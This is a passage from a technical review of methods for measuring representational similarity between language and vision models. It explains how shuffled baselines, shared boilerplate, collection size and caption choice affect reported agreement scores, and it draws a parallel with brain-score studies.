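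The researchers then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models, using 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned pictures. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. A high correlation means that more capable language models agree more with vision models, regardless of how high the agreement is overall.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
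|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual k-NN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The paper concludes that the apparent convergence in overall geometry was largely an effect of width and depth, while the convergence in neighbour lists is real. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the result for unbiased CKA supports the conclusion. Calibration did not reduce the CKA scores themselves to zero, and all 204 pairs of models were more similar than chance by both types of score, with p-values below 0.05.

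The researchers also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs and depends on exactly how close they are. After calibration, it showed no agreement for most pairs of models. They therefore proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how near. Comparisons between video and text gave similar results, with neighbour agreement trending upward for the larger video models but calibrated CKA showing no such trend.

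This is good evidence that the rise in neighbour agreement isn't a by-product of model size. But shuffling can't show whether the agreement comes from the texts' content.

### Why boilerplate survives a full shuffle

As with the translated sentences, a full shuffle breaks every match between the paired texts at once, including ending, length, website and subject. A match in any one of these is therefore enough to raise the real score above the shuffled one.

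The paper explicitly defines a score of zero as "no relationship" between the two sets of activations. Two models that both sort pages by closing line do have a relationship, so the correction isn't designed to bring their score to zero.

A small informal test posted on a forum compared six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, using unbiased CKA and 10,000 prompts. Between families, the best pair of layers scored only 0.18 to 0.22, compared with 0.91 for two Llama models. None of 500 shuffles reached the scores between families, so these are clearly above chance. But the prompts came from the Pile, which mixes web pages with computer code, scientific papers and other sources. Models that agreed only on which source each text came from would also score above a full shuffle, so the significant result does not show that these models agree on anything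 more.

How high a score grouping alone can produce is easy to calculate. Take 2,048 texts and $k=10$, so that chance gives 10/2,047, or 0.005. Suppose every text belongs to a group of 26 with the same closing line. Both models choose each text's ten neighbours from its own group, but at random and independently of each other. Each text has 25 candidates, so the expected score is

$$\frac{10}{25}=0.40$$

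which is 80 times the chance level. The models agree on nothing except the closing lines. A score of 0.4 is also the one that Wolfram and Schein calculated to be all but impossible by chance, and grouping makes it the expected result.

In general, groups of $g$ texts give a score of $k/(g-1)$, as long as each group has more than $k$ texts. With $k = 10$, groups of 101 would give 0.10, and groups of 11 would give 1. Smaller groups would score lower, because part of each list has to come from outside the group. Groups of six would give about 0.50.

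The share of texts that belong to a group matters just as much. If only a tenth of the texts are in groups of 26 and the rest have random neighbours, the score is

$$0.1\times 0.40+0.9\times 0.005\approx 0.044$$

This is still nine times the chance level, and a full shuffle would find it highly significant.

### Shuffling within groups

The remedy is to shuffle texts only with others from the same group. The appendix of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends such restricted shuffles when samples come in groups or clusters, because the p-values are invalid otherwise. A restricted shuffle keeps any agreement that the grouping produces and removes the rest, so it also works well as a test for surface features, although the paper doesn't propose that use.

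In the example, model 2's list for a text contains ten random members of the text's group. After a shuffle within the group, the list contains ten other random members of the same group. The expected score is therefore still 0.40. The real score is no higher than the shuffled one, so the agreement comes entirely from the grouping.

The table adds invented cases with 2,048 texts and $k=10$. In the second row, the texts in no group are shuffled among themselves.

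| What the two models agree on | Real score | Full shuffle | Shuffle within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing lines only, all texts in groups of 26 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| Closing lines only, a tenth of texts in groups of 26 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| Content only, which has nothing to do with the groups | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Closing lines, and partly on content within each group | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.40 |

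The first and third rows have the same real score and the same full-shuffle score, so the last column is needed to distinguish boilerplate from content. In the fourth row, rescaling the score with 0.40 as the zero point gives 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, whereas using the full shuffle as the zero point would leave it at about 0.55.

Restricted shuffles also work for CKA. Two invented models have a CKA of 0.90 when they share only a property that splits the texts in half, and shuffling within the halves leaves it at 0.90. Unlike regression, a restricted shuffle requires no assumption about how the property affects the activations. However, it can't reveal shared content obscured by the models' different surface features, because it changes only what the score is compared with. Subtraction can raise the score in such cases.

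With real web pages, the researcher has to know which group each page belongs to, just as LEACE needs labels. A page whose ending is unique can only swap places with itself, so all its agreement carries over into the baseline. If most pages were like this and the researcher left them in place, the baseline would nearly equal the real score, and content would wrongly appear to contribute nothing. Shuffling these pages among themselves, as in the table, avoids the problem.

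For length, one would have to divide the texts into ranges. Narrow ranges hold length more nearly constant but leave fewer texts to swap.

The most serious difficulty is that groups often share a subject. If 26 pages have the same closing line because they come from one sports site, a shuffle within the group also preserves the similarity that comes from the pages all being about sport. A restricted shuffle therefore underestimates the contribution of content, while with a full shuffle everything above chance is counted as content. Reporting both would give a range. In the fourth row, content would account for between 0.15 and about 0.545 of the score.

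The same procedure could test the diagonal structure in an affinity matrix, since it works for any summary of the matrix, including the gap between the average score near the diagonal and the average elsewhere. One would compute this gap for the real pairing and for several hundred shuffles within groups of pages with the same ending. If the shuffled gaps were as large as the real one, the endings alone would be enough to produce the diagonal.

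### Hubs and the chance level

When two models share hubs, their neighbour lists can also overlap by more than $k/(N-1)$. A full shuffle doesn't account for this either, because it moves one model's hubs to different texts.

One can calculate a chance level that takes hubs into account. Let $p_j$ be the share of neighbour lists in the first model that contain text $j$, and $q_j$ the share in the second. If the lists are otherwise unrelated, the expected score is about

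$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j\,q_j$$

Without hubs, this chance level reduces to the usual $k/(N-1)$. If 20 of the 2,048 texts each appear in 10% of the lists in both models, and the other texts are all equally common, it rises to 0.023, nearly five times the usual level. That is small compared with a score of 0.4, but nearly half of a score of 0.05. The calculation requires only a count of how often each text appears in the lists, without labels or shuffling.

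### Comparison with reported scores

These calculations roughly indicate which published scores grouping could explain. The two lists for the ice-climbing article share seven of ten neighbours. Choosing both lists at random from the same group of about 15 members would produce that much overlap on average. Wolfram and Schein show their average scores only in plots, and without a count of the repeated endings, it is impossible to estimate how much of those averages the endings could explain.

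Huh and colleagues' highest score between language and vision models was 0.16, on 1,024 captioned pictures. Two models that agreed only on how to sort these pictures into 16 categories of 64 would score 10/63 on average, which is also about 0.16. Agreement on fairly coarse categories could therefore produce this score.

Gabriel and colleagues' result holds up better. Excluding code and foreign languages, 32% of the first set of inputs had the same nearest neighbour in two models. If each category, such as questions or unfinished sentences, had 20 inputs and each model's nearest neighbours were random within the category, the models would agree on only 1/19 of inputs, or about 5%. The models must therefore share something finer than the categories, which could be meaning or particular words that two inputs have in common.

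## Changing the test inputs: which texts carry the agreement

A researcher can also leave the similarity score uncorrected and change the texts or pictures. If the score describes the two models, it shouldn't depend much on the choice of inputs. But in the 24-model study, the diagonal disappeared when the inputs were random strings. According to Quanta Magazine, how to choose representative inputs is one of the main disagreements over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

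### Neighbours for lack of alternatives

Every text in a comparison set has ten nearest neighbours, even if nothing in the set resembles it. A random sample of 2,048 web pages may contain only one article about ice climbing, so that article's nearest neighbours will be about something else.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. They used each model to find neighbours for those same pictures and captions in larger collections. The largest had 1 million items from the same Wikipedia dataset and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. In the language model OpenLlama-3B, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.50 with 1,024 candidates and 0.76 with a million.

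As the neighbours got closer, the models agreed on them less. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the mutual k-NN score between OpenLlama-3B and the vision model DINOv2 fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 for $k=1$. Koepke and colleagues illustrate the reason with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both matches are sensible, but they count as a disagreement because they are different items.

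The step to 15 million also replaces Wikipedia with LAION, so size isn't the only thing that changes, but the score had already dropped within the Wikipedia data. Choosing the best pair of layers again at each size didn't prevent the drop, and neither did replacing the captions with generated descriptions of about 500 words.

Picking the same ten items out of millions is harder than picking them out of 1,024, so some decline might occur between any two models. Koepke and colleagues therefore ran the same test on three pairs of models that process the same kind of input:

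- OpenLlama-3B and OpenLlama-13B, two language models from one family;
- the base and giant versions of DINOv2;
- DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions.

With up to a million Wikipedia items and $k=1$, the score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for the two language models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for the two versions of DINOv2. None of the three control pairs lost more than about half of its agreement, whereas agreement between text and pictures fell roughly fiftyfold. This makes it unlikely that the score itself caused the drop. But the only language models in this control are closely related, so it doesn't establish that agreement between Llama and Gemma would be as steady.

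### Removing near-duplicates

Larger collections contain more duplicates, which can raise the score for a trivial reason. If a picture and its caption both appear twice, the two copies are each other's nearest neighbours in any model. Koepke and colleagues first removed duplicate pictures. They reduced each picture to a 64-bit fingerprint of its coarse pattern of light and dark, and treated two pictures as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most two bits. They then removed captions that exactly repeated another caption.

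The second pass turned up repeated captions that resembled boilerplate. After the first pass, about 5% of the Wikipedia items still had a caption that occurred more than once. "Coat of arms" appeared 2,716 times and "Town hall" 2,361 times. In the LAION sample, "Patent Drawing" appeared 10,027 times. Exact matching doesn't catch captions that differ by a word or two, such as captions naming the coats of arms of two different towns, so groups of similarly worded captions probably remained.

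Such groups matter more in a comparison of two language models than in a comparison of a language model and a vision model. Both language models receive the repeated wording, and a larger collection contains more texts with nearly the same words. The OpenLlama pair's steady score could therefore reflect shared wording as well as shared subject matter.

### How coarse the shared categories are

Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between text and pictures stayed stable as the collection grew if they kept $k$ at one hundredth of the collection's size. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the items within them differently.

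Koepke and colleagues also interpret the neighbour agreement that survives a shuffled baseline in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* as agreement on coarse categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so the neighbourhood is not very close. They see the neighbour lists and overall geometry that the paper contrasts as two views of the same overlap.

This fits the small collection, where agreement on 16 categories would be enough for a score of 0.16, as calculated earlier. With 15 million items, the same 16 categories would give a score of only about 0.00001. The measured 0.008 is hundreds of times higher and would require about 12,000 categories of 1,250 items each. So the models either share much finer categories than "dogs" or "beaches", or pick the same near-duplicates. The second explanation is plausible because most of the matches Koepke and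 colleagues show from the large collections are near-duplicates that their filter missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels. They also argue that a high multiple of chance isn't what matters, since models with identical representations would agree on all neighbours at every scale, not on about 1% of them.

They examined the coarse structure more directly with photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and generated captions. Agreement between language and vision models was 83–92% of the agreement among vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. For one pair of models, the three leading principal components carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with only those three components and 0.55 with all of them. CKA therefore made the two kinds of model look more alike than RSA did because its formula gives more weight to large components.

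### A reply about captions

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) respond to a different part of the critique. Koepke and colleagues had extended Huh and colleagues' comparison to 55 language models and found that the trend towards more agreement in more capable models levelled off on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A line fitted to the older models predicted the recent models' agreement less accurately than the recent models' average did.

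Herbst and colleagues found that the trend depends on the captions. They compared 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the models' agreement with the vision model DINOv3:

| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and agreement |
|---|---|
| Short generated captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Original Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Long descriptions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
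| The same descriptions, summarised to 10% of their length | 0.59 |

The last row suggests that length isn't the main factor. Herbst and colleagues think the trend appears only when captions are clean and informative about the picture. The trend also depends on how capability is measured, since agreement on DOCCI didn't correlate significantly with scores on a test of school mathematics.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A correlation across all models can be positive even if the newest models fall below the line fitted to the older ones. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs in their main experiments, so they haven't answered the objection that agreement measured on a sample this size may concern only coarse categories.

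Both papers show that the choice of captions affects the score. Agreement between language and vision models peaked at 0.143 in one comparison on the Wikipedia captions, but exceeded 0.3 on DOCCI and on COCO, another set of captions written by people. Captions also affect agreement between language models. On the original Wikipedia captions, RSA between two language models from different families was 0.75. When Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini describe the same pictures, RSA was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every pair of language models they tested, regardless of description length.

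This increase of about 0.2 came entirely from changing the texts, though the reason for it is less clear. The generated descriptions contain more information about the pictures, but they also come from a single model following a single prompt. Within each set they have similar lengths and a common format, so length and format can't explain much of the agreement, but stock phrases still could.

### Whether the ranking of model pairs carries over

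Even if scores rise and fall with the inputs, one might hope that the order stays the same, so that the two most similar models on one dataset are also the most similar on another. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. They computed CKA for every pair of models on every dataset. For datasets $A$ and $B$, this gives two lists of scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$, with one entry for each pair of models. Their measure of consistency is

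$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}(s_A,s_B)$$

which they computed for all pairs of datasets, within and between groups of models.

Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity kept roughly the same score across datasets, while pairs in the middle varied more. The ranking of pairs by similarity was more consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, than among models trained to classify images or match them with text. Architecture, model size and training data made less difference. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, published in 2025, calls the training objective "a crucial factor", whereas the first version of the paper called it the most crucial one. The weaker wording seems right, because the models weren't assigned their objectives at random, and objective, data and architecture tend to go together.

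Nearly all large language models share the objective of predicting the next token, so the result gives some reason to expect a stable ranking among them. But Ciernik and colleagues tested only vision models, whose self-supervised objectives differ from next-token prediction.

A stable ranking would also be weak evidence about the effect of surface properties. Suppose three pairs of language models score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on news pages and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on film reviews. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, although every pair scores 0.3 lower on the reviews, perhaps because the reviews have no closing lines. A property present in every dataset, such as text length, could even keep the ranking stable. The published version's plain-language summary draws only the safer conclusion that models whose similarity changes with the dataset probably don't share an understanding of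 the world.

### Sentences on which models agree

All these scores describe a whole collection. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, instead measured how much a group of models agree on each input. Their method works as follows:

1. Rotate each model's activations to fit a common template as closely as possible. The first template is the average of all the models' activations.
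2. Average the rotated activations to get a new template, and repeat until the template stops changing.
3. Apply the same rotations to new inputs. For each input, average the cosine similarity between the activations of every two models.

For $N$ models, with $y_{pj}$ as the rotated activation of model $p$ for input $j$, the score is

$$S_j=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\cos(y_{pj},y_{qj})$$

Rotations leave the distances within each model unchanged. Once the rotations are fixed, an input's score, unlike its neighbour list, doesn't depend on which other inputs are in the test. The score still depends on the inputs used to fit the rotations. In a check with images, the scores for a category left entirely out of the fitting set were largely unrelated to its usual scores.

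For text, Saha and colleagues used 1,500 English sentences, each six words long. The models agreed most on plain descriptions of everyday scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair. They agreed least on technical statements, fragments and what the researchers call "web/SEO-like artifacts", meaning the kind of web text written for search engines.

The researchers then related agreement to several sentence properties using partial correlations, which measure the link with one property while holding the others constant. Predictability, measured by the probability that GPT2-XL assigns to the sentence, had the strongest link, at 0.19. The partial correlation was 0.14 for how easily a sentence calls up a mental image and about 0.04 for how common it seems in everyday language. Even the link with predictability is modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in agreement that the other properties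 leave unexplained.

Texts that end in boilerplate may be over-represented among those on which models agree, because closing lines such as "Follow us on Twitter" recur on many pages and are therefore highly predictable. Saha and colleagues didn't test this, and their sentences are too short to have a body and a closing line. The low agreement on text written for search engines counts somewhat against it, but that text often contains rare words and abbreviations, whereas "Follow us on Twitter" consists of common words in a familiar order.

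The inference would be easy to test on the 2,048 web texts by reporting mutual k-NN separately for pages with and without a repeated ending. If the pages without one scored near chance, nearly all the agreement would come from the pages with one. Suppose instead that the overall score is 0.40, and that the tenth of pages with a repeated ending average 0.70. The other pages would then average about 0.37, and the repeated endings would directly account for little of the total.

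### A precedent from brain recordings

Researchers who compare language models with the brain have already had a similar dispute. In these studies, people read or listen to text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. The researchers give a language model the same text, fit a regression that predicts the recordings from the model's activations, and test it on recordings left out of the fitting. The accuracy of these predictions is called the model's brain score.

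*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three datasets from an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. In that study, GPT2-XL had the best brain scores of 43 models. On one dataset, it explained all the variance that wasn't noise. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting words.

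The first problem was that the 2021 study assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Feghhi and colleagues built a dummy model with no linguistic information. It gives similar vectors to sentences in the same passage and unrelated vectors to sentences in different passages.

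With random splits, the dummy model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments of the main dataset, in which people read short passages. It accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When whole passages were left out instead, the dummy model could predict nothing, by construction. The GPT2-XL layers that looked most like the brain also changed, from the early and late layers with random splits to the middle layers with whole passages left out.

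Feghhi and colleagues then left out whole passages and asked how much of GPT2-XL's brain score simple features could explain. If $R^2$ is the share of variance explained on the test data, the percentage accounted for by a set of simple features $M$ is

$$\Omega=\left(1-\frac{R^2_{M+\text{GPT2-XL}}-R^2_{M}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right)\times 100\%$$

For example, suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 4% of the variance, the simple features explain 3.5%, and both together explain 4.5%. GPT2-XL then adds only 1 percentage point to the simple features, so they account for 75% of its score. The actual results for the passages were as follows:

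| Simple features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained copy of GPT2-XL with random weights, position and length alone accounted for 98% and 100%. Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested that the high scores of untrained models might mean the models' architecture is inherently brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues explain the role of length more simply. They added up the activations of all the tokens in a sentence. Even with random weights, each token's activation contains a small component that doesn't average out to zero, so the sum of these components grew with the number of tokens.

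### Follow-ups and replies

The same group extended the analysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) by using position together with word rate, the number of words during each recording. When whole passages, sentences or stories were left out, these two features accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's score on recordings from electrodes and nearly all of its score on recordings of people listening to stories. On the passages, they accounted for over 85% when combined with fixed word vectors. Three other language models gave similar results.

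Hadidi and colleagues also found that the choice between last-token reading and pooling affected which models looked brain-like. On the passages, they compared models that read only from left to right with models that also use later words. The left-to-right models scored significantly higher in 51% of comparisons with last-token reading, but in fewer than 10% with mean pooling or sums.

Reviewing a 2025 draft of this paper in *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) agreed that random splits had undermined the earlier results but warned against generalising from three small datasets. They have ten, five and five participants, and two of the datasets use short, isolated materials. Nastase also noted that studies with about 100 participants have found that better word prediction goes with higher brain scores, and that many studies already control for word rate. The published paper limits its conclusions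 accordingly, reporting that only one of the 28 studies it reviewed on other datasets used random splits.

Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that correlations between language models and brain recordings persist after reducing the number of dimensions and with other similarity measures. These checks test whether the result depends on the choice of score, but they wouldn't remove the effect of position or length.

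Position is also hard to interpret, in much the same way as websites and topics. In the electrode recordings, activity in many places rises over the course of a sentence, probably because readers are building up its meaning. Position can therefore predict the recordings either as a nuisance variable or because it tracks comprehension. A high percentage for position shows that the data can't separate GPT2-XL's contribution from something simpler, but it doesn't show that the brain responds only to position.

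If a comparison of language models fits a rotation or regression, and pages from one website are in both the fitting and test sets, the fitted map can succeed on the test pages partly because it has already learned the site's template. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of retrieving language from brain recordings, avoids the equivalent problem by putting all recordings of a stimulus in the same set. Comparisons using web text could likewise keep each website's pages in one set. The study also cuts all recordings into three-second windows so that duration can't help with the match.

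### What different inputs can show without labels

Enlarging the comparison set while keeping $k$ at 10 would be a useful test for web text because it doesn't require identifying the shared closing lines. Suppose 1% of pages share a closing line, and each model's 10 nearest neighbours for such a page are a random draw from the rest of that group. In a set of 2,048 pages, the group has about 20 members, and two models' neighbour lists would share just over half their entries (10/19) on average. In a set of a million, the group has 10,000 members, and the average overlap would be about 0.1%.

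A collapse on this scale would suggest that the models agree on little more than which broad group a text belongs to. If the score held up, as it did for the two OpenLlama models on captions, the models would have to agree on finer distinctions. Those distinctions could still be of either subject or wording, because a million pages include both more articles about ice climbing and more pages that invite readers to follow the same author.

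Switching to another collection of texts is harder to interpret because subject, style and length change along with the endings, as they did with the film reviews in the 24-model study. Even if the score stays the same, the endings could still explain it, since the models might group news pages by their closing lines and film reviews by the ratings at the end.

With labels, a researcher can build comparison sets that differ in one known respect. For example, if each page's web address is available, one set could contain a single page per website and another many pages per website, with the same mix of subjects in both. Higher agreement in the second set would point to something that pages on the same site share besides their subject. This comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the closing line, because a site's pages also share a layout and a house style, and different sites can use the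 same invitation to Twitter.

*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that researchers who compare networks with brains need to manipulate the images themselves to remove confounders. For web pages, that would mean deleting the closing lines from the same texts, as suggested earlier. A researcher without labels could find many of these lines by searching for final sentences that recur across pages. Researchers would need to manipulate length and language separately.
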